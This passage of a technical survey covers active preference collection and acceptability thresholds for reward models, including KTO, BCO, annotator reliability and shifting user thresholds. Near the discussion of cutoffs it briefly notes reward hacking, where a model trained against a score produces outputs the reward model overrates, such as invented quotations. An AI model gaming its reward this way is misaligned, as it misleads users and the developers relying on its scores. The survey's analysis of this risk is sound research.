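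Applying the bound at the start of training is also a problem. The variance in the theorem uses rewards implied by how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Before the first update these rewards are all zero, so the variance is zero for every prompt and the bound implies that nothing can change. But the gradient, by the paper's own formula, is not zero if the labels consistently favour one response. A further theorem replaces the implied rewards with those of a separate reward model, but adds an error term. If that model's rewards reach 4, the error term starts at 8 or more, while the variance never exceeds 0.25. The case for preference variance therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

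In the main experiments, a reward model labelled the best of the five responses as preferred and the worst as rejected. Guo and colleagues trained two language models on prompts from two datasets and measured how often a judge model preferred the trained models' responses to a reference model's, correcting for length. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance raised win rates by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points compared with training on a random half.

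They also compared preference variance with choosing the prompts that had the largest gap between any two responses. Preference variance did better in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. They say its lead widened with a smaller, less reliable reward model, but the figures are mixed. On one of the two datasets, going from the largest reward model to the smallest raised the lead from 0.4 to 1.1 points with the length correction, but lowered it from 2.0 to 1.0 without the correction.

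In a final test, they trained on the highest-variance tenth of the UltraFeedback prompts, using the dataset's original labels. The length-corrected win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe these labels as human, but they come from a language model, as Melikidze and colleagues make clear. The test also lacked a comparison with a random tenth of the prompts, so it can't separate the benefit of high variance from the effect of using less data.

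### Whether the criteria conflict

The rules can select completely different pairs. The next table shows four possible comparisons, with intervals of two standard errors on each side of the estimated reward difference. The last column applies to the start of DPO training, when every label has the same weight in the language model's update. If people prefer A with probability p, labels for B cancel some of the labels for A, leaving a share of 2p − 1.

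| Pair | Estimated difference | Interval | D-optimal score | D − abs(ĝ) | Share of training push that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.057 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.2 to 5.8 | 0.085 | −0.2 | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 0.0002 | −5.4 | 99.5% |

The closest-pair rule selects pair 1, Zhao and Jun's simpler rule selects pair 2, and the D-optimal rule selects pair 3. A rule that selects the pair with the largest possible gap, like DeltaUCB, selects pair 4. Pair 4 is the best training example of the four, but asking a person about it would yield about 0.025 bits of information, because the program already assigns a 99.8% probability to one answer.

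The conflict comes from using the same pairs both to question people and to train the language model. A human answer is most useful when the program can't predict it, but a training pair is most useful when one response is clearly better. A developer can ask people about pair 2, use the answers to improve the reward model, and then train the language model on pair 4 with a label from the reward model. ADPO already does part of this, because it trains on confident predictions without asking anyone. Preference variance can be added to either approach, because it selects prompts rather than the responses to compare.

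Even for a reward model, predicting every preference correctly may be the wrong goal. In the example with ten pairs, about 90% of the answers were about a near-tie in which people prefer the better response 52.5% of the time. If the reward model gets that pair wrong, the user receives a response whose reward is only 0.1 lower. Asking so many questions about near-ties is worthwhile only if small differences matter, for example when they recur across thousands of prompts.

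No experiment has compared the two positions directly. Zhao and Jun did not test a rule that selects pairs with large gaps, and Melikidze and colleagues did not test one that selects pairs whose intervals contain zero. The closest evidence is the reward model column in the earlier table, where InfoMax scored slightly above random pairs and DTS, which often pairs two excellent responses, scored well below them. But InfoMax uses only the width of the interval, so its result is little evidence for or against Zhao and Jun's rule.

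The source of the labels may also affect which rule does better. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback gives essentially the same answer each time it compares the same pair. People would often contradict one another, or themselves, on a near-tie, which could make pairs with large gaps even more useful for training. People might also disagree with the judge about which gaps are large.

### Human labels where model labels are doubtful

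RLTHF, a method that Yifei Xu and colleagues published in 2025, gives the easy pairs to a language model and the doubtful ones to people. It works in four steps:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. The program trains a reward model on these labels.
3. The reward model scores the pairs again. If it gives the labelled winner a much higher reward, the label is probably right. If it gives the winner a similar or lower reward, the label may be wrong.
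4. People check some of the doubtful labels, and the program retrains the reward model and repeats the process.

Xu and colleagues report that RLTHF matched training on human labels alone when people labelled only 6–7% of the response pairs. They tested it on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and a set of Reddit summaries.

The method finds inconsistent mistakes more easily than consistent ones. If the language model sometimes confuses two similar responses, the other labels will reveal the error. If it always prefers the longer response, the reward model will learn the same preference and score those pairs confidently, so people may never see them. A developer could guard against this by also sending people a small random sample of the confident pairs.

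The table shows where the labels came from in each study.

| Study | Source of the labels | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, ablations | A program that knew the true reward | No consistent gain over random queries |
| ADPO | Mainly a language model | Same performance with about half the labels |
| BAL-PM | People, before the study | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Zhao and Jun, main test | People, before the study | Better predictions from the same number of labels |
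| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | One sixth of the pairs for fine-tuning |
| Guo and colleagues | A reward model or a language model | Top tenth of prompts beat the full set |
| RLTHF | A language model, plus people's earlier answers | 6–7% of the human labels |

BAL-PM, RLTHF, and Zhao and Jun's main test provide the best evidence about human labels, but all three reused answers that people had given to an ordinary mix of easy and hard pairs. An annotator who saw only the doubtful pairs would probably take longer over each one and might answer less reliably. A method that needs 33% fewer labels could therefore save less than 33% of annotators' time.

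## Putting an acceptability cutoff on a learned reward

A reward model trained on comparisons only ranks responses, however well the designer chooses the comparisons. If it scores one piece of criticism at 1.3 and another at 2.1, the designer still won't know whether either is good enough to show. The designer can use acceptability labels to find out, as long as people accept higher-scoring responses more often.

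### The missing zero point

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so a constant c added to every reward cancels out:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Comparisons therefore cannot determine c, no matter how many are collected. Three responses with rewards of 5, 4 and 2 would produce the same choices as three with rewards of −3, −4 and −6, even if a user would accept all of the first three and none of the others. Liu, Shi and Sun advise interpreting only the rankings that a learned reward produces, or fixing its zero by convention.

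*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses one such convention, in which all the items' scores add up to zero. Zero is then the average score, and an item with that score may be excellent or terrible.

The constant can also differ between prompts, because people compare two responses to the same prompt. A score of 2 need not mean the same thing for a poem as for tax advice.

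Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an early argument for comparisons, treats the missing zero as an advantage. A trainer may want stricter standards as a system improves. Absolute scores would then need continuous adjustment, but the same model of comparisons would keep working. This helps with training, but a designer deciding whether to show a response still needs a standard. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is optimal for best-of-N sampling, where a program generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. If all N responses are bad, however, the program still returns a bad one.

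### Searching along the reward score

The designer can treat the reward score as the scale and search for a threshold on it:

1. Generate a pool of responses and sort them by reward score.
2. Choose a target level, such as 90% acceptance, and a tolerance, such as 4 percentage points.
3. Show a person a response at a chosen score and ask whether it is acceptable.
4. Use the answers so far to choose the next score.
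5. Stop when the search has located the cutoff, and from then on show only responses that score above it.

Binary search over 1,000 responses needs ten labels if every answer is reliable. If answers are unreliable, any cutoff where people accept between 86% and 94% of responses is within the tolerance. The capacity formula from the section on answers near the threshold gives 0.0132 bits per label for this target and tolerance. Identifying one of 1,000 positions takes 9.97 bits, so the leading term of the label count is about 755.

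The real number is higher because of the lower-order terms. Gretta and Price give only the growth rate of these terms, but if the constants in them were all 1, they would add about 900 labels at 95% confidence. Gretta and Price's lower bound implies that any method that works on every rising curve must average at least about 645 labels.

These figures depend on the answers being independent, so the designer needs a different response for each label. If only 50 of the 1,000 responses have scores within the tolerance, a search that concentrates there will soon run out of new ones. Responses are easy to generate, so the designer could sort 100,000 of them into 1,000 groups by score and draw a new response from the chosen group each time.

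### What a fitted curve saves

A designer who assumes a logistic curve needs fewer labels. If s is the width parameter of the curve in units of reward, the acceptance rate rises from 86% to 94% over about 0.94s. An estimate of the 90% point with a standard error of 0.2s falls inside that range about 97% of the time. Reaching that precision takes about 280 labels at scores near the 90% point. If the designer knows s, they can instead find the 50% point, where labels are most informative, and add 2.2s to it, which takes about 100 labels.

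| Approach | Labels | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | Every answer is reliable |
| Logistic curve, queries at the 50% point | About 100 | The curve's shape and width |
| Logistic curve, queries near the 90% point | About 280, plus those needed to get there | The curve's approximate shape near the target |
| Gretta and Price's algorithm | 755, plus lower-order terms | Acceptance never falls as the score rises |
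| Binary search, repeating each question | About 4,100 | The same |

The noisy method that needs the fewest labels is also the most fragile, because it relies on the designer's value for s. If that value is 20% too small, the cutoff will end up where people accept only 85% of responses instead of 90%, and more labels at the 50% point won't correct the error. Querying near the 90% point avoids most of this risk.

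The designer also has to decide whether the 90% applies to responses exactly at the cutoff or to all the responses shown. If people accept 90% of responses at the cutoff, they accept more of those above it. On a logistic curve with scores spread evenly over the next 4s, they would accept about 97% of everything that passes. If the 90% applies to all the responses shown, the designer could use a much lower cutoff, at which people accept only about 55% of responses.

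### Letting people reject both responses

Instead of searching after training, a designer can collect the missing information during the comparisons. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a third option to each comparison, which is to reject both responses. They set the reward of rejecting to zero, so the probability of choosing response A becomes

P(choose A) = exp(R(A)) / (1 + exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

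The 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. With only one response, the formula reduces to the logistic curve for an acceptability label, and a reward of 2.2 means a 90% chance of acceptance. Adding a constant to R(A) and R(B) now changes the probabilities, so the data determines a separate zero point for each prompt. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about factual questions than about creative ones.

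Some datasets already contain such answers. Rho and Lee report that HelpSteer2-Preference labels cases where neither response is valid, but that its creators removed those cases before training.

The zero point also depends on the proportion of rejections in the data. Engineers often rebalance a dataset when one answer is rare, which would shift the zero point here. Suppose people judge single responses and reject 10% of them, and an engineer resamples the data so that half are rejections. Every reward then falls by 2.2, and a response that people accept 90% of the time gets a reward of zero. This error comes from keeping or dropping examples according to their answers, not from choosing which responses to ask about.

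Rho and Lee tested their method on a small language model that continued film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. With ordinary best-of-N sampling, the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210 as N went from 1 to 32. More samples give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly scores 5% of the bad responses to a difficult prompt above zero, the chance that at least one of 32 bad responses scores above zero is 81%.

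They raise the cutoff as the number of samples grows, from 0.26 for four samples to 0.75 for 32. The program draws 16 responses, checks the best one against the cutoff for 16, and draws another 16 if that response fails. If nothing passes the higher cutoff for 32, the program can withhold its answer. This reduced the mistakes from 210 to 63 and lowered the average true reward only from 0.486 to 0.466.

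The counts are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating error rates. The paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts, but 210 mistakes at its reported precision of 88% would mean about 1,750 accepted responses. The simulated judges were also very inconsistent. They accepted even a response with the highest possible score only 73% of the time, so no cutoff could have met a 90% target.

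### When a higher score does not mean more acceptable

A search along the reward score fails if the reward model misses something that people care about. Suppose the writing assistant's reward model favours detailed criticism but can't detect misquotations of the user's draft. Detailed remarks contain more quotations, so they contain more misquotations. If 15% of the highest-scoring remarks contain a misquotation and the user rejects all of those, acceptance at the top of the scale can't exceed 85%. It may rise to 88% in the middle of the scale and then fall. A search for the cutoff that gives 90% acceptance would still return a score, and the individual answers might not show that anything was wrong.

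Labelling a random sample of responses from above the cutoff would reveal the problem. With 300 labels, the standard error of the acceptance rate is less than two percentage points. The sample should include the highest-scoring responses, few of which are labelled during a search for the cutoff.

Combining prompts that people judge by different standards causes another kind of error. Suppose half the prompts have their 50% point at a score of −2 and the other half at 2, with s = 1. Average acceptance across both groups reaches 90% at a score of 3.4. At that score, people accept 99.6% of responses to the lenient prompts but only 80% of responses to the strict ones. A cutoff of 3.4 also blocks many good responses to the lenient prompts, for which acceptance reaches 90% at a score of 0.2. The designer can search for a separate cutoff for each type of prompt or use one of the boundary-learning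 methods described earlier.

Recent work tests calibration, a related but different property. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on conversations with users and tests how well its scores predict the better of two responses. Accuracy rose with the gap between the scores, and reached 87% on the half of the predictions with the largest gaps. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests how well Bradley-Terry reward models pick the best of four responses, and reports results for the ten best calibrated. It leaves out the benchmark's questions with several correct answers, the category closest to a test of acceptability.

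Neither test shows whether acceptance rises with the score. A reward model could predict every comparison with the right probability and still have no meaningful zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point and recommends an additional calibration step before anyone uses reward scores to block unsafe responses. A common way to do this is to fit a logistic curve to labelled examples. If the labels record acceptability, the fit estimates a threshold, as the threshold search does, but from examples that the designer didn't choose for that purpose.

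A good cutoff can stop working when the system changes. Best-of-N sampling lets more responses to difficult prompts reach the cutoff, but for any one prompt, a response with a given score is as acceptable as before because the language model still writes the same kinds of responses. Training the language model against the score is more disruptive because it changes the responses themselves. The model may learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, such as long remarks full of invented quotations. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, where a system earns high rewards through loopholes and produces outcomes nobody wanted.

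The designer therefore has to check the cutoff after each round of training, a kind of readjustment that comparisons were meant to avoid. A check takes less labelling than a new search. With 100 labels on new responses near the cutoff, the standard error is three percentage points, so the designer would usually notice a fall in acceptance from 90% to 80%.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

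Many chatbots let users rate a single response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model directly on such labels. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO defines the reward of a response, r, as the logarithm of its probability under the current language model divided by its probability under the model before training. It then computes

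p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r − z₀)))

Here z₀ is the reference point and β, often 0.1, sets how quickly p changes. With the default weights, the loss is 1 − p after a thumbs-up and p after a thumbs-down. Training therefore pushes the rewards of good responses above z₀ and those of bad ones below it.

The size of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the Fisher information of an acceptability label. Responses near the reference point have the most influence, and those far from it have almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this helps protect against mislabelled examples, but note that KTO may also ignore difficult but necessary examples. KTO does not use p(1 − p) to decide which responses people should label.

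KTO doesn't search for the reference point either. In theory, the reference point z₀ is the average reward of the model's own responses, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Generating responses during training is slow, so in practice KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages those rewards, and replaces a negative average with zero. The result helps keep training balanced, but it doesn't correspond to a target such as 90% acceptance.

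Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or outperformed DPO, which trains on pairs, for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Without the reference point, KTO scored 49.5%, so the reference point accounts for only part of KTO's lead over DPO. KTO also outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the remaining ones more weight.

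Most of these labels did not record whether a person found a response acceptable, because the researchers derived them from existing comparisons. They labelled the preferred response good and the other bad, which they call a naive assumption. If a person compared two excellent responses, one of them was still labelled bad.

*Binary classifier optimisation* (BCO) has a more explicit zero point. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) train the language model as a classifier that separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down responses, using the same kind of reward as DPO. They prove that the classifier's loss is always greater than the DPO loss for the same responses, so reducing it also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

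The ceiling can be far too high if the rewards are not centred on zero. Suppose a good response has a reward of 3 and a bad one has a reward of 1. The DPO loss is 0.13, but the classifier's loss is 1.36, mostly because the classifier classifies the bad response as acceptable. Subtracting 2 from both rewards cuts the classifier's loss to 0.63 and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a shift, δ, halfway between the average rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and update it as a moving average during training.

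This shift acts as a threshold, but the acceptance rate at δ depends on how common each label is. Suppose the rewards of good and bad responses follow bell curves centred on 3 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is 2 regardless of the mix of labels. Half of the responses with a reward of 2 are good if the two labels are equally common, but 90% are good if thumbs-up labels are nine times as common as thumbs-down labels. A designer who wants a particular acceptance rate still has to find the cutoff with labels that reflect the actual mix of responses.

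BCO also corrects for differences between prompts. A chatbot that writes well but codes badly will collect its thumbs-up labels mainly on writing and its thumbs-down labels mainly on coding. Jung and colleagues give more weight to thumbs-down labels on prompts that resemble those in the thumbs-up set. In one test, a language model judged the trained model's responses against those of GPT-3.5 Turbo:

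| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 12.2% |
| With the reward shift | 13.8% |
| With the prompt correction | 14.8% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.2% |

The researchers made the labels in this test from helpfulness scores, counting 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so they had set the standard of acceptability before training began. They also found that KTO improved on the starting model by only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, so KTO's advantage in the original experiments does not hold everywhere.

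Later papers apply KTO to other kinds of feedback. *Step-KTO* (2025) uses it for yes-or-no judgements of individual steps in mathematical reasoning, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it for programming. Both still calculate the reference point from how far the model has moved. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which the model only classifies a response as good or bad, starting from even odds. For a good example, r − z₀ then equals (1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the model's probability that the response is good. This is zero when p is one half, so the reference point does coincide with a 50% threshold in this case.

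### Choosing the cutoff with the highest payoff

A designer who knows the value of each outcome can calculate a target acceptance rate. Suppose showing an acceptable response has value 1, showing an unacceptable one has value −9, and withholding a response has value 0. If people accept a response with probability p, showing it has an average value of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 90%. The designer can then search for the 90% level as before.

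The search is much harder if the payoffs are unknown and change with the cutoff. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Thresholds with Latent Values and Censored Feedback*, give the example of a company that pays people to complete tasks and must choose how many questions to put in each one. Longer tasks provide more data, but fewer people will finish them. If a person finishes a task, the company sees how much it was worth. Otherwise, the company gets nothing. It never learns the longest task the person would have accepted.

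Zhang and colleagues prove that no finite number of queries can guarantee a nearly optimal threshold in general, even if the payoff never falls as the threshold or the person's willingness rises. In their counterexample, one threshold somewhere between 1/2 and 9/16 gives an average payoff of 11/16, and every other threshold gives at most 9/16. The feedback shows whether a queried threshold was below the best one, so a binary search can get arbitrarily close to it, but getting close does not raise the payoff above 9/16.

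The problem is solvable if the payoff is smooth enough that it can't jump upwards as the threshold rises. If the payoff never falls as the threshold rises, it is also enough that people's willingness is spread out, without large groups at single values. The number of queries needed for a payoff within ε of the best then grows as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. One way to achieve this is to try about 1/ε evenly spaced thresholds and test each about 1/ε² times. Halving ε therefore takes about eight times as many queries. Halving the tolerance in a search for a target acceptance rate takes only about four times as many, because an acceptance rate below the target shows which way to move the cutoff, while a low payoff doesn't.

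Filters on chatbot responses also produce censored feedback. Users can rate only the responses that pass the filter, so their ratings may show that the cutoff is too low but can't show directly that it is too high. The designer has to show a reviewer some of the blocked responses to find out whether the filter is blocking good ones.

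## Thresholds that differ between people or change over time

Some groups of users have no shared threshold. Suppose half of the writing assistant's users accept criticism up to 0.3 on a bluntness scale from 0 to 1, the other half accept it up to 0.7, and everyone answers reliably. If each query goes to a random user, the probability of a yes is 100% up to 0.3, 50% between 0.3 and 0.7, and zero above 0.7. Every setting between 0.3 and 0.7 then fits the definition of a 50% threshold.

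Probabilistic bisection would still settle on one of them. It queries the posterior median, where its model gives each answer a 50% chance, and in the gap each answer does have a 50% chance. The posterior therefore narrows about as fast as it would for one person with a real threshold. One run might end at 0.35 and the next at 0.62, both with a small estimated uncertainty.

A slight imbalance between the groups also moves the pooled threshold a long way. If 51% of users are in the tolerant group, the 50% threshold is 0.7, and if 49% are, it is 0.3. It takes about 10,000 answers to distinguish 51% from 50% by two standard errors. A 90% target avoids the problem here, because the 90% threshold is 0.3 with either mix.

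With only one answer per user, the designer can't tell whether users disagree with one another or are each undecided. The pooled curve would look the same if every user accepted half of the remarks in the gap. The designer can find out by asking each user about two different remarks at 0.5. Users with sharp thresholds give the same answer twice, while undecided users give different answers half the time. If the thresholds are sharp, the designer can search for each user's threshold separately.

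### Population statistics from one answer per person

A designer can still estimate how thresholds vary across the population when each person answers only once. Meister and Nietert (2021), in *Learning with Comparison Feedback*, assume each person has a hidden whole number from 1 to n + 1. The learner picks a number q and finds out only whether the person's number is at most q. For the writing assistant, the hidden number is the mildest setting the user rejects, or 1,001 if the user accepts all 1,000 settings.

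If the people are a random sample from a fixed population, finding the median is the same as Karp and Kleinberg's coin problem, so the number of people needed again grows as (log n)/ε², where ε is the permitted error as a share of the population. By this measure, any setting in the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 is a correct median.

Meister and Nietert mainly study a harder case, in which people arrive in any order. Tolerant users might sign up first and strict ones later, or an opponent might choose each person's threshold after seeing the earlier queries. Their method picks every query at random and uses the answers at each setting to estimate the share of people who reject it. For n settings, it learns the whole distribution to within ε, with probability at least 3/4, from a number of people proportional to (n log n)/ε². With the constants in their proof, 1,000 settings and an error of 10 percentage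 points require about 2.7 million people.

Without randomness, no method can guarantee a small error in this case, because an opponent who can predict each query can make a population with low thresholds give the same answers as one with high thresholds.

Okoroafor, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries*, reduce the number of people to a constant times (log n)/ε³. For the same 1,000 settings and 10-point error, that is about 100 times fewer people, ignoring constants. They start from a method that asks each person about several settings, then change it to ask about only one of those settings, picked at random, and give the answer extra weight to stand in for the others. They also prove that a fixed population would need as many people, up to a constant factor. However, the estimate describes everyone asked so far, so it can be out of date for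 the newest users.

The mean is much easier to estimate. If the learner picks a setting at random, the chance that a user accepts it is proportional to that user's threshold, so the share of acceptances gives the mean threshold. Meister and Nietert prove that the typical error after t people is at most 1/(2√t) of the scale, whatever order they arrive in. With 400 people, that is at most 25 settings on a scale of 1,000. But the mean for the two groups above is 0.5, which is too blunt for half of the users and milder than necessary for the rest.

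### Ranking responses when users' thresholds are unknown

Differences between users' thresholds can also help rank responses. A user who accepts two responses doesn't reveal which is better, but a user whose threshold lies between them does, by accepting only the better one. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study how many such judgements it takes to rank a set of items. They assume that users answer reliably, agree on the order and differ only in their thresholds.

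The algorithm keeps the items in ordered bins and divides one bin with each new user. Suppose earlier users have sorted 12 responses into bins A, B, C and D, from worst to best, with three in each, and a new user's threshold falls inside bin C.

1. **Search.** The program runs a binary search over the bins, asking about one response from each bin it tries. The user rejects a response from B, so the threshold is in B or higher. The user accepts one from C, so it is in C or lower.
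2. **Isolate.** The program alternates between B and C until an answer settles which bin contains the threshold. The user rejects another response from B, which settles nothing, and then rejects one from C, which shows that the threshold is in C.
3. **Split.** The user rates the remaining response in C, and the program divides C into accepted and rejected responses.

This takes five ratings instead of 12. Most users' answers help much less once the bins are small. The remaining uncertainty is the total difference in rank between the two most different orders that fit all the answers. If scores and thresholds have the same distribution, it is about 2n²/m for n items and m users, when m is much larger than n. For 100 items and 10,000 users it is 2, which means one neighbouring pair is still in doubt.

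Each useful user adds one bin, and 100 responses can fill at most 100 bins, so at most 99 of the 10,000 users contribute to the ranking. The program could skip the others if it knew the thresholds, but it doesn't, so it has to ask each of them at least one question. Sorting 100 responses by comparisons takes only about 660 questions, because any user can answer any comparison. A perfect ranking from ratings would take an infinite number of users on average, because two scores can be arbitrarily close.

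The number of users needed also depends on whether their thresholds fall in the same range as the responses. If all the responses are in the upper half of the scale but the thresholds are spread evenly over the whole scale, the same accuracy takes twice as many users. A five-point rating scale gives each user four thresholds instead of one, which cuts the number of users needed to a quarter.

### Choosing whom to ask

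Annotators may also share a standard but differ in how reliably they apply it. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three well-known RLHF projects treated all their feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

The usual remedy, according to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, is to give each annotator j a reliability parameter β in the Bradley-Terry formula:

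P(annotator j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βⱼ(r(A) − r(B))))

An annotator with β = 0 answers at random, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The Fisher information in one answer about the difference in reward is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. The next table shows this for a large and a small difference.

| β | Chance of the correct answer, difference of 1 | Information | Chance of the correct answer, difference of 0.2 | Information |
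|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 55% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 60% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 69% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 83% | 8.9 |

When the difference is 1, the most reliable annotator is the least informative, because they almost always pick A, which shows that A is better but not by how much. A less reliable annotator occasionally makes mistakes, and how often they do so indicates how large the difference is.

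In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) use this effect to choose annotators. For each comparison, their program asks the annotator whose answer it calculates should most improve its estimate. They tested it on restaurant preferences with 21 simulated annotators whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 queries, it learned the reward weights more accurately than a program that always asked the most reliable annotator. Their program favoured reliable annotators early on, when it still had to find out which restaurants were better, and less reliable ones later.

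That experiment compared restaurants at random, so many pairs clearly differed in quality. A threshold search can instead move its query towards the threshold. At the threshold, p is one half and the information is β²/4, so the most reliable annotator is always the best choice.

Freedman and colleagues add a penalty for asking each annotator and let the program decide whether and when to ask. In their main simulation, a program recommends conferences to a student and can consult three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. This program earned more reward than programs that collected all their feedback first. The comparison favours the new method because the other programs could ask only the professor with β = 0.01, who, in the paper's example, picks the more relevant type of paper at most 52% of the time.

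These methods need an estimate of each annotator's β. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving every annotator the same comparison many times. If one picks the better response 90% of the time and another 70%, the log-odds are 2.2 and 0.85, so the first annotator's β is about 2.6 times the second's. In a simulated test with two annotators, they call their estimates accurate, but the mean squared error was 0.061, which means a typical error of about 0.25 when the more reliable annotator's β was 1.

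A single reliability number for each annotator may also be too simple. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) note in *The Expertise Problem* that the same person can be an expert on one part of a task and not on another. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets reliability depend on the context and uses the D-optimal rule to choose the conversation and the annotator together. A program could then send medical questions to a doctor and coding questions to a programmer.

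All of these selection methods assume that annotators want the same thing. Suppose 60% of users accept criticism up to 0.7 and the rest only up to 0.3. A model with one threshold, at 0.7, would treat every refusal from the strict users between 0.3 and 0.7 as a mistake. It would then give those users a low β and might stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased reliability estimates could exclude some groups' views in this way. Before choosing annotators, the designer has to decide whether to learn an average threshold, one for each group, or one for each person.

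### When the threshold moves

A single user's threshold can also change. Someone who gets used to the writing assistant may come to accept blunter criticism. *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (Gao, Maranzatto and Reyzin, 2022) analyses a search for a target that moves at most B times in R rounds. In each round, the program proposes a setting, and the user says whether it is right, too blunt or too mild. Each answer is wrong with probability q.

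The program updates its posterior after each answer as in probabilistic bisection. It then moves a small share of the probability at each setting to the settings the target could have moved to. If the target can move to at most Δ other settings at a time, the average number of wrong proposals is at most

(log₂ n + B log₂ Δ + R × H(B/R)) / (1 − H(q))

H is the entropy used earlier. The first term accounts for finding the target, the second for where it moved, and the third for when it moved. Gao and colleagues also construct cases where no method can improve on this bound, except in lower-order terms. The table gives the bound for 1,000 settings, 1,000 rounds and answers that are 80% reliable.

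| How the threshold moves | Wrong proposals, at most |
|---|---|
| Never | 36 |
| Ten times, each time by one setting | 362 |
| Ten times, each time to any setting | 685 |

The bound is strict because a proposal counts as wrong even if it misses by one setting. In the second row, about 290 of the 362 come from the third term, because a run of unexpected answers could come from either a shift in the threshold or bad luck. If the threshold moves by one setting more often than about once every 25 rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and guarantees nothing.

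Without the extra step, the posterior recovers slowly after a shift because it gives old answers as much weight as new ones. Suppose a user's threshold is 400, and the program has collected 50 answers that distinguish 400 from 600. Typically 40 of them favour 400 and 10 favour 600. Each answer changes the odds by a factor of 4, so the lead of 30 gives odds of 4³⁰ to 1 in favour of 400, or about a billion billion to one. If the threshold then moves to 600, every ten new answers give 600 a net gain of six, so cancelling the old lead takes 50 new answers. If the program had collected 500 answers before the shift, it would need 500 new ones.

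The extra step limits how confident the program can become. If the program assumes a 1% chance in each round that the threshold moves, possibly to any setting, no setting's probability falls much below 1 in 100,000. After a move, the new threshold then becomes more probable than the old one within about 14 answers, however long the program has been running. The drawback is that the program never becomes fully certain, even when the threshold stays still.

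Robbins and Monro's shrinking steps have the same weakness. For a user with s = 20, the best constant c is 80, so after 100 answers each step is 0.4 settings. If the threshold then moved by 200 settings, the estimate would take more than 14,000 further answers to reach it. A staircase with a fixed step of 10 would take about 20 answers. Fixed steps keep the estimate scattered around a stable threshold, but they follow a moving one better.

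### How the search changes people's judgements

The search can move the threshold, because it determines which examples people see. Levitt's listeners, for instance, had slightly different thresholds after a "yes" than after a "no". In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues reported a larger effect. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, and as blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. Judgements of threatening faces and unethical research proposals shifted in the same way.

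A threshold search changes the mix of examples in a similar way. It soon shows mostly borderline remarks, whereas in ordinary use most remarks may be mild. Suppose a user's threshold is 638 when the remarks they see average 638, and it falls by one setting for every five that the average falls. If remarks average 300 in ordinary use, the threshold falls to about 570. With s = 20, a remark at 638 would pass half the time during the search but only 3% of the time in ordinary use.

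The designer can test for this by running two searches with different users, one starting with mild remarks and the other with harsh ones. If the two give clearly different thresholds, the examples are affecting the judgements. Mixing borderline remarks with ordinary ones, in the proportions that users will see, should reduce the effect. But if four in five remarks are ordinary, users have to make five times as many judgements to give the same number of informative answers.
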